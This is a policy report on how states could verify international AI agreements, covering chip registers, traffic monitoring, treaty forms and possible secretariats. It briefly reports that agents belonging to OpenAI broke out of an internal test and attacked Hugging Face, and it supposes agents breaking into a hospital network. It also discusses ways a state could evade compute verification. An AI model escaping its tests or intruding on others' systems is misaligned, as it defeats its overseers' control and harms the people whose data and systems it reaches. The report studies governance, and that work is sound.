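Two chips can round numbers slightly differently, so repeating honestly declared work may not give exactly the same result, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within the margin allowed for rounding. The saved copies also contain the model's weights, which would make the trusted computers an attractive target for thieves. The most important limitation is that repeating declared work can show that the developer described it correctly but cannot reveal a second run on chips the developer never declared.

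Some of the technology needed for verification already exists. Confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, keeps data encrypted while a program uses it and lets the chip confirm which program is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it ready now for limited use on low-sensitivity computations. Protecting a frontier model's weights against a rival state would require heavy investment in data-centre security. As of December 2026, no government is known to have used such a method to check another's training runs.

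### Registers, power lines and cables

Infrastructure-based methods start with a register of chips, like the one Belfield proposes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sort the checks that could follow into three groups: whether a chip is still where it should be, whether its user is legitimate, and whether the user is doing something forbidden with it. They examine methods that exporters, auditors or the US government could introduce in about a year, and suggest these could also help monitor an international agreement.

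These checks concern chips that American rules already control. Under a treaty with China, only the Chinese government could supply figures for the chips that Chinese companies make at home. The United States would have to report the much larger number of chips in its own data centres. This would resemble the exchange of missile lists under the INF Treaty, but on a larger scale. American and Soviet inspectors started with a few hundred declared sites and a few thousand missiles, while AI inspectors would start with millions of chips.

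Satellites and electricity records can help find sites that a state has left off its list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses an estimate that outside observers can detect a facility with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, but notes that the estimate comes from a single analysis and that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, that many chips would need about 350 days to train the trillion-weight model, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than three days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's ban begins. Outside observation could therefore support a limit on the largest runs, while a low threshold would require access to many more buildings.

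Inspectors could monitor the cables between machines inside a declared site. A model answering a question may send its user only a few thousand bytes, but two groups of chips training one model together normally have to merge their changes to its weights after every step. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, that means sending 2 terabytes, which would take almost 11 minutes over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, the limit MIRI uses to define a chip cluster. A training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. A device that measured only traffic volume could therefore expose ordinary large-scale training across separate groups, or make it very slow, without reading anyone's data.

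Developers are working on training methods that merge changes less often, so a traffic limit would need regular revision. Much of reinforcement learning also consists of a model answering questions, which looks like normal use. The same device could also help detect unauthorised copying of models, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes may be easier to detect because frontier models are so large. At 1 gigabit per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to leave the building.

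A chip could also count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key that nobody can extract. This would give inspectors the most precise information at the lowest cost, if both governments trusted the manufacturer. China has shown little sign of that trust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. American officials would be just as suspicious of a report signed by a Huawei chip.

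### Three reports from mid-2025

The UN advisers' brief appeared in June 2025, and two longer studies followed in July. In one, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still found that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances. It expected verification of AI development and deployment in data centres to be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. That condition matters because governments have spent very little on such a system since then.

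The other July study proposes six largely independent layers of verification for data centres with thousands of advanced chips. The first layer consists of security features built into the chips. The second and third use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, so the inspecting state does not have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The last three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The study draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. These sources can help find weaknesses in a design, but they cannot replace trials, and engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices.

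Redundancy is the scheme's main attraction. If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, a violator would have a one in 64 chance of escaping them all. But a government that trained a model on unregistered chips at a secret site would avoid the first three layers together, raising its chance of escaping to one in eight. It could further reduce the risk of being caught by choosing staff who would never talk. The layers look strongest against a company that cheats at a declared site.

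*How to Catch a GPU* also acknowledges that it does not cover how the United States and China would check that the other enforces the rules at home, or what either would do after finding a violation. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before the technical limits do. The INF dispute supports that warning. American intelligence agencies had detected a missile they considered illegal, but the United States and Russia still argued about it for five years.

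### Building instruments that both sides trust

When a monitoring device is installed in a rival's data centre, the host suspects that it will send secrets home, and the inspectors suspect that the host has rigged it to hide violations. Nuclear engineers partly address both fears by having the inspecting side bring several identical devices. The host picks one at random for use, and each side takes others apart to look for hidden changes. This works less well for advanced chips, which contain billions of components too small for an ordinary workshop to examine, so the monitoring devices should be as simple as possible.

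The two governments could develop such devices together before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research, because it requires rivals to share relatively little that would make their AI more dangerous. The paper cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. In 1974 the two states had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had not yet ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. They ratified it in 1990, after the experiment and further negotiations.

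An equivalent for AI might use an old model whose secrets are no longer valuable. Each country could train a copy in one of its own data centres while the other's engineers tried to work out how much compute the run had used, relying only on the agreed instruments. The host could then try to deceive them. Both sides would learn how often the instruments fail, which they cannot learn from a literature review or interviews.

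Publishing the results would be risky because work on verification could guide evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. But keeping every weakness secret would be worse for a treaty, because each government would then have to trust instruments without having seen how they fail.

### Have great powers ever given up their best weapon?

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager raise a more basic objection in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that great powers have not given up a powerful weapon without a substitute. If advanced AI promises a decisive military advantage, governments will not forgo it because verification instruments have improved.

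The history of arms control mostly supports the view that states give up weapons more readily when they have other weapons to rely on. When the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, they kept bombers, submarines and long-range missiles that could hit the same targets. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. In 1946, by contrast, the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and both countries went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

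The rule is less firm than it sounds, because it rests on few cases and "substitute" can be interpreted broadly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, even though nothing else could have protected their cities. A defender of the rule can reply that no such defence worked at the time, so neither side gave up anything powerful. But a rule that can explain away every exception in this way is a poor guide to a new case.

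The objection also applies much more to some AI treaties than to others. It is strong against MIRI's agreement, which would require the United States and China to stop building more capable models. Existing models might be an adequate substitute for military purposes, but nothing would replace the economic growth that both governments expect from better ones. An agreement to report large training runs and test the resulting models would not require either country to give up a weapon. New START let the United States and Russia each keep up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and still gave both regular inspections, because each wanted to know what the other had.

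The balance between the two countries may matter more than the lack of a substitute. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories must keep their lead. He called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said China was probably many years behind in making chips. A government that believes this will see little benefit in a cap that applies equally to both countries. It might still want inspections if it feared a surprise, but China would then be opening its data centres to a rival that intended to stay ahead.

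Governments could also stop seeing more capable AI as a usable weapon. American officials found biological weapons easier to renounce because a general could not be sure where the disease would spread. A model that escapes its owner's control would be no more useful in a war than those weapons. The Center for American Progress argues that researchers need time, above all, to learn how to control advanced AI, and that the United States and China could create that time together. Trump has not been persuaded so far. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

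## Framework conventions and the Council of Europe treaty

The United States and China have so far agreed on little more than talks and an incident channel. Governments that recognise a common problem but cannot agree on detailed rules often begin with a framework convention and negotiate protocols later. The Council of Europe treaty, the only binding AI treaty that states have signed, takes this form.

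### Ozone and climate

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas identify three kinds of clause that a framework convention normally contains. The first states the aims. The second sets broad duties, such as an obligation to "take measures" or develop policies. The third creates the bodies that will continue the work, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat. Any protocol added later is a separate treaty, and members of the convention can choose whether to join it. The alternative to a framework convention is a detailed treaty on a single issue, with no plan for later agreements.

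The treaties on the ozone layer and the climate both began with a framework convention, and their histories could hardly be more different.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Vienna Convention, adopted March 1985 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted May 1992 |
| First protocol with binding cuts | Montreal Protocol, adopted September 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, adopted December 1997 |
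| Protocol in force | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| Time from convention to binding cuts | Under 4 years | Almost 13 years |
| Who had to make cuts | All members, with ten extra years for developing countries | Industrialised countries only |
| Result | Members have phased out nearly all the listed chemicals | World emissions are well above their 1992 level |

The Vienna Convention mainly committed its members to research and to exchanging information, and it set no limits on any chemical. Two months after its adoption, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave governments a reason to act quickly. Only a few companies made the chemicals responsible, and the largest expected to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol required members to report their production and trade every year and restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members. Its members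 can also tighten the cuts for chemicals already listed without a new round of ratifications, by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus.

Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and nobody could replace them in a few years. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The climate convention did require every member to report its emissions, so a form of monitoring began long before any state had to cut them.

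AI partly resembles both cases. A few companies build frontier models, much as a few made the ozone-depleting chemicals. But governments expect a large part of their future growth to come from AI, and they have no substitute for it. Even the pace of the ozone negotiations might be too slow. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would fall to about a sixteenth of its starting level in the 30 months between the two ozone agreements.

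### The Canadian proposal

The most complete plan for an AI treaty of this kind is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It sets out three aims for the convention and suggests nine protocols.

| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Realise and share the benefits of AI | Access to safe AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods such as vaccines; sharing the income from AI |
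| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation by highly persuasive AI; military use |
| Make legitimate decisions about AI | Decisions about future AI that affect everyone; worldwide debate on human-level and sentient AI |

The convention itself would create a conference of the parties and perhaps no other institutions, because negotiating them would take time. Monitoring would come with the protocol on public safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating that protocol first, since the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. A core group of states could adopt the protocol before the rest.

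The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the whole world.

1. **Negligible risk.** Each state regulates as it likes.
2. **Manageable risk.** Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities can issue under common standards.
3. **Tolerable risk.** Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
4. **Unacceptable risk.** Nobody may build it until researchers find adequate safety measures.

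A political council would set the boundaries between the tiers, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that apply them and do their work in countries that have none. It would also monitor states and companies. Every member would have to cooperate with verification, including monitoring of the relevant AI facilities on its territory. If the agency found a breach, it would recommend a response, and the council could impose sanctions.

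Suppose a company plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The commission would estimate the risk from the training compute, the model's size and tests of earlier systems. If its estimates ranged from manageable to unacceptable, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators rely on the most cautious ones, so nobody could train the model. This rule gives developers a reason to improve the science of risk assessment. But it would also let a minority of pessimistic scientists stop frontier development, and governments would fight over who sits on the commission. The strict drafts avoid that fight by setting a fixed threshold in FLOP, though the threshold then goes out of date.

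The plan's main weakness is that the duty to accept monitors is in the safety protocol, which states may decline. A state could join the convention for the shared benefits and attend the conferences without ever admitting a monitor. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do want the protocol to apply to every state eventually, since a dangerous system could harm people anywhere.

### When the form works and when it stalls

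Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention suits AI for two main reasons, one of which is political. Without such a convention, they expect the United States and its allies to write a treaty on model safety, while China gathers the countries left out around a rival treaty on sharing AI's benefits. A convention with duties vague enough for both groups to accept would keep them in one system, and more demanding protocols could follow.

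The other reason is that nobody yet knows which rules AI will need. Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma. At first they cannot foresee the technology's effects, and by the time they can, people depend on it and the rules are hard to change. A detailed treaty written in a hurry might keep bad rules in place for decades, because a treaty with many members is very hard to amend.

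The same vagueness can make the treaty ineffective. Governments may treat a minimum duty as all they have to do, or ratify the convention and stay out of the protocols. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so they will probably be deadlocked over the protocols too. The first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect ten years after the convention. A weak treaty can also give the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem.

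They propose a hybrid convention, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach. It set precise rules on transport, and its members promised to settle liability later. An AI convention would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and would make access to markets or to some benefits of AI depend on compliance. Most usefully for monitoring, it would include a basic verification system from the start, and the conference of the parties could develop that system without a new treaty.

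It is harder to say what states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for those words without accepting any particular duty. They also suggest that the convention might prohibit highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban drafted in those terms would already look outdated. The detailed part of a hybrid should probably cover procedures, such as who reports what and when, because these become outdated more slowly than descriptions of dangerous technology.

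### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has been open to signatories since 5 September 2024.

Members must make sure that the use of AI respects seven principles, including human dignity, equality, privacy and accountability. The convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. Suppose a city in a member state uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit. The authorities would have to assess repeatedly how the system affects people's rights and reduce any harm they found. Rejected applicants would need enough information to challenge the decision, and somewhere to complain. If applicants dealt with a chatbot, the city would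 have to tell them so. The state would also have to consider banning some uses of AI, and to give an independent domestic body the power to oversee compliance.

Members would have to do much less internationally. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each must report to the conference of the parties on what it has done to carry out the convention. The conference will choose the format of the reports, which will mainly describe laws and policies. It can discuss how to interpret the text, exchange information and consider amendments, but it has no inspectors.

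The convention also leaves out much of what a monitoring body would want to see. European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) lists the exemptions:

- **National security.** The convention does not cover these activities, although members declare their understanding that such work must still respect international human rights law.
- **National defence.** The Council of Europe's own statute puts this outside its remit.
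- **Research and development.** Systems not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies.** The full duties cover companies that act for public authorities. For all others, each state chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures".

Norway chose to apply the full duties to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

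### How the exemptions got in

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default. American officials refused because Congress had not given the president authority to regulate most private AI. The two sides swapped positions on national security. The Americans wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments with little respect for human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree.

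Each side got the exemption it insisted on, so the final text covers less than either had wanted. The Commission wanted the United States to sign, and it could give way on companies because the EU was about to adopt its AI Act, which would bind companies operating there anyway. The Biden administration signed, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify. The concession on companies remains in the text for all other states.

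By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, 20 states and the EU, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record. Only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Because the EU acts for its 27 member states here, those three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed. As of December 2026, no further ratification is known and the convention is not in force. Even if four more ratifications arrived this month, it would not take effect until April 2027, because it has a waiting period of at least three months.

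### Why it is not a monitoring treaty

The convention would reveal little about frontier AI, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates. The agents belonged to OpenAI, a private company, and broke out of an internal test. Even if the United States had ratified the convention, it could have chosen "other appropriate measures" for OpenAI. A lawyer might argue that the test fell within the convention because it affected other people's data. But nobody would have had to notify another government, and no foreign official could have asked to see the transcripts.

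Hoxtell judges the convention's effectiveness only by its influence on public authorities, national laws and international norms, and expects the exemptions to limit that influence. Much will depend on the conference of the parties, whose first members will write its rules. If they require detailed reports, they may improve compliance but deter other states from joining. Hoxtell is more positive about the convention's durability, because its principles do not refer to any particular technology. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has lasted for the same reason.

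The Council of Europe also gives practical help. It has worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the British AI research centre, to develop a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course in June 2025. A government writing its first AI law may find this help more useful than a treaty on training runs.

Members could in theory add a monitoring protocol, but the convention would be a poor foundation for one. Defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit. China took no part in the negotiations, and Villalobos and Maas note that outsiders can join only if every member consents. India has never signed the Budapest Convention, partly because it had no say in the drafting, and China could raise the same objection to this convention.

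### Rules for the biggest banks

In July 2026 the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published a plan that takes the opposite approach. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) argues that negotiators are wrong to try to govern AI as a whole. A binding treaty would cover only two dangers: that people lose control of frontier systems, and that somebody uses advanced AI to do harm by biological, cyber or military means. Governments and companies would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, model documentation and a common format for incident reports. States would decide everything else for themselves, including rules on content, data and industrial policy.

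The model is banking regulation after the financial crisis of 2008. Governments agreed on stricter standards for the few banks whose collapse could bring down others, rather than trying to write one set of rules for every bank in the world. To find these banks, the Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors, calculates each large bank's share of its sample's total in five categories: size, cross-border business, links with other institutions, complexity, and services that others could not easily replace. A bank whose average share reaches 1.3 per cent goes on the list, and supervisors can add others by judgement. The roughly thirty banks on the list must hold extra capital and plan for their own orderly failure.

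The score measures a bank's share of the total, so it does not go out of date when the whole industry grows. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise apply the strictest duties to any developer with more than a given share of the world's AI compute. Those duties would cover the leading developers in any year, although a smaller developer with a better method could still build something dangerous.

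Stauffacher instead proposes a fixed figure between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, together with demonstrated abilities well beyond earlier systems. The UN's Scientific Panel would review the figure at set intervals. The choice within that range matters because the lower figure would include a trillion-weight model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the higher one would not. Testers can also establish a model's abilities only once it exists, which is late for a rule about losing control.

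The banking comparison supports a narrow treaty better than a binding one. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until governments write them into national law. They work fairly well because national supervisors could already inspect banks' books and a crisis had just shown every finance ministry what failure cost. AI supervisors have less of either advantage. Stauffacher also says little about how to check compliance with the binding part, and he leaves incident reporting to the voluntary part.

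He does identify a problem that any national security exemption would make worse. Armed forces now use commercial cloud services, so the same data centre may serve a hospital, a frontier developer and an army. If a treaty exempted military activity as broadly as the Council of Europe convention does, a government could withdraw its most important sites from monitoring by giving each some military work.

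### Broad and weak, or narrow and strict?

Supporters of a broad, weak convention can point out that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives when a UN advisory body counted them in 2024. A convention that deals with benefits as well as dangers gives those countries a reason to take part and a vote on later decisions. It also sets up a conference and a secretariat before the next crisis. The Vienna Convention was weak too, but it had already given diplomats a place to negotiate when scientists found the ozone hole.

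Those who prefer a narrow, strict treaty reply that most countries have no frontier developers, so their membership adds little to what a monitor can see. A few precise duties are easier to verify than many vague ones. Governments may also commit to specific duties more readily if they know the treaty will leave the rest of their AI policy alone. Stauffacher adds that rules based on what a system can do apply equally to American and Chinese models, which should make the rules acceptable to rivals. That seems optimistic, since the two countries would carry nearly all the burden, and the United States has rejected global regulation outright.

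The Council of Europe's experience suggests that weak duties do not reliably bring quick membership. Its negotiators accepted weaker duties to attract more states, but more than two years after the signing ceremony the treaty has one ratification. That choice also made the treaty much less useful for monitoring, because its exemptions cover most frontier development. Still, a strict text would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and the United States would almost certainly not have signed.

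The two approaches differ most if the second step never comes. A broad convention without protocols gives its members only meetings and reports about national policy, while a narrow treaty still provides a small, working monitoring system, provided that the states with frontier developers have joined. The hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend therefore looks better than a pure framework convention, as long as its text contains at least one monitoring duty that applies from the first day.

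A duty to report serious incidents is the most plausible candidate. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a bilateral channel for this, and the duty needs neither inspectors nor a compute threshold. Negotiators would still have to define an incident.

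## Where the secretariat could sit

Even a convention with a single duty, to report serious incidents, needs an office to receive the reports. Governments could give this work to an existing organisation or create a new one, and the better choice depends on how much else they want the office to do.

Suppose a developer in Seoul discovers that its agents have broken into a hospital network in Nairobi. The secretariat would record the developer's report, warn the Kenyan government and put the case on the agenda of the next conference. Engineers might then run the model to see whether it would do the same again. If the developer's account was in doubt, inspectors might visit the data centre to check the original records.

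No existing organisation is equipped for all of these tasks, which need different staff, equipment and legal powers. Any established organisation can run a conference, which mostly involves translating documents, booking rooms and counting votes. Collecting reports requires a secure database, an officer on duty at night and rules about who may read what, because a report can describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Evaluating a model requires a large number of chips, as well as engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. Inspectors need a legal right of entry and a lot of practice.

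### What the United Nations has built so far

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. The panel summarises existing research once a year and does not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the list of members.

The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Dialogue produces discussion and a summary by its chairs, and it cannot bind anyone. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the American delegation there argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs,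 while the Chinese delegation presented its country's cheap open-source models as a public good.

The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that most non-government groups ranked safety first, whereas governments prioritised building up their own AI skills and infrastructure. Only governments vote, so a UN secretariat for AI would probably find it easier to get money for training courses than for inspectors.

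Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, makes a harsher criticism in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*. He writes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that none has an arrangement for evaluating training runs. In his view, the UN deals with the effects of AI but is absent from the places where companies build it. British and American institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should go without the same assurance. He also describes how the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone and two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it, without anyone outside the United States having a say.

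Accascina would start with a small evaluation unit, assembled from what the UN already has, such as its International Computing Centre. Developers would extend their voluntary agreements with the UK and US governments to include the unit. This could begin without a treaty, which is an advantage. But the computing centre runs IT services for UN agencies and has little experience of testing frontier models, and any developer could stop cooperating whenever the results became embarrassing. Accascina's own example also shows that the US government can cut off foreigners' access to an American model, and that would include a UN unit.

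His comparison with the IAEA has a similar weakness. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the agency because both preferred openness on both sides to secrecy on both sides. But inspection was largely voluntary at first, so neither country learned much about the other's weapons from the agency. That history gives little reason to expect that a UN office would soon gain access to the leading laboratories.

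UN Secretary-General António Guterres puts legitimacy first. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Defenders of the UN can also argue that a body with 193 members could hear from victims of AI incidents anywhere, even if the developer's government wanted to keep an incident quiet. In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm before the developer did. Wide membership would not improve the quality of model tests, though, and developers would soon ignore a secretariat that could only pass on complaints.

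The UN has also run its own inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear one. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and the Security Council replaced the commission that December. Its successor put the inspectors on the UN payroll. An evaluation unit that borrowed engineers from a national institute or an AI company would face the same suspicion of spying.

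### The telecommunication union as a registrar

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva has more engineers working in a field close to AI than any other UN agency. It has 194 member states, and hundreds of companies and universities take part in its technical work. It organises the yearly AI for Good summit and writes technical standards, including a video compression standard that most phones use. Its current AI work includes methods for marking where a picture or video came from.

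The legal scholar Jianyun Huang explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that ITU standards are recommendations, which gain force when governments write them into national rules. A recommendation would be enough to establish a common incident form or a common way of counting FLOP, if governments wanted one, but it would not oblige anyone to fill in the form.

The ITU also keeps a register that resembles the chip registers in several draft treaties. Before a state brings a satellite into use, it files the frequencies and orbit with the ITU, whose staff check them against earlier filings and record them. But the ITU has no inspectors. States filed plans for many satellites that nobody intended to build, in order to reserve frequencies and orbits, and the ITU had to respond by setting deadlines and demanding evidence such as launch contracts. With a chip register, states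 would instead gain by listing too few chips, and deadlines would not reveal the ones they left out.

The United States would probably object as well. In 2012 it and many of its allies refused to sign a revised ITU treaty because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet. A proposal to let the ITU supervise AI would revive that dispute.

### Three hosts without China

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of 38 mostly rich countries, has come closest to running a reporting system for frontier AI. Since 2025 it has collected and published voluntary reports from developers on how they apply a G7 code of conduct. It also has a common format for describing AI incidents. Its staff are mainly policy analysts and statisticians, who could run a register but not test a model.

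The OECD normally decides by consensus, which would let a member block criticism of itself. Its working group on foreign bribery sends examiners from other countries to visit the state under review and question its officials and companies. The group's "consensus minus one" rule prevents that state from vetoing the report. A monitoring convention could use the same rule whichever organisation hosted it.

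An AI convention could rent offices and administrative services from the OECD and still have China on its council, even though China is not an OECD member. The Financial Action Task Force on money laundering has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters, but it makes its own decisions and has its own members, including China since 2007. Beijing might still reject a location so closely associated with the West.

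The Council of Europe will have to provide the secretariat for the conference of the parties to its own AI convention, so it could organise meetings and reports for another treaty at little extra cost. It also has experience with inspections. Its committee of independent experts may visit prisons and police stations in member states without warning, and the committee's reports stay confidential unless the state agrees to publish them or refuses to cooperate. These visits show that European governments can accept surprise inspections in a sensitive area. But the committee's members are mostly lawyers and doctors, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the Council.

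Most of the public officials who know how to test a frontier model work for national AI safety institutes. In November 2024, the European Union and nine countries, including the United States but not China, formed a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have given the same models the same tasks in several languages and compared the results, which any treaty relying on tests will need to do. However, the network is a forum with no founding treaty, no inspectors and no power to demand a model from a company.

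A convention could use the institutes as the chemical weapons treaty uses laboratories. The OPCW sends samples from each case to at least two approved laboratories in member states, and regularly checks those laboratories with samples whose contents it already knows. An AI secretariat could have two institutes from different countries test each model, and occasionally include a model with a hidden dangerous ability to see which institutes found it. Chinese institutions could qualify by passing the same checks, whether or not they joined the network. The main obstacle is that a developer would be very reluctant to send its weights to a foreign institute the way the OPCW ships sealed samples, so the testers would have to travel to the model.

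### The organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed a global body for cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation to the annual World AI Conference the next day.

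*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also create working groups and subsidiary bodies, and give observer status to any non-member state, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

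According to SESEC, WAICO has three priorities: helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards, making different systems compatible and supporting open-source software.

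SESEC's summary of the WAICO agreement mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but not monitoring, inspection or a duty to report. Huang argued a week after the signing that WAICO should monitor compliance and set binding safety standards. He also proposed that it run a facility for evaluating frontier models under a separate protocol with its own voting rules. He would limit WAICO to civilian AI, which would leave unresolved the problem of data centres that serve both companies and armies.

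The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more states, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, joined soon after the ceremony. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, since these states have about two-fifths of the world's people, a large share of them in China.

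The countries that did not join matter more for monitoring than those that did. SESEC's list of 37 members includes no G7 or EU country, and India, South Korea and Singapore are also missing. Graylin and colleagues note that no major Western democracy signed. Most members have no frontier developer, so WAICO could at present monitor frontier AI development in China but not in the United States.

The organisation is still being set up. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first state to do so. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, wrote in its *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how the organisation would work or who would pay for it. It seemed to her mostly a way to group projects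 that China already ran with individual countries. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies had not been very successful. She thought this offer was more attractive than most but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she believed in it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Chinese official as saying that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

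Western analysts disagree about what WAICO is for. Some see a rival institution that will set standards, and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology, before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others see a programme of training and infrastructure that fits well with the UN's plans. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society thinks the first group is right about China's intent and the second about the programme's content. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers and contribute to technical work on evaluation standards instead of boycotting it.

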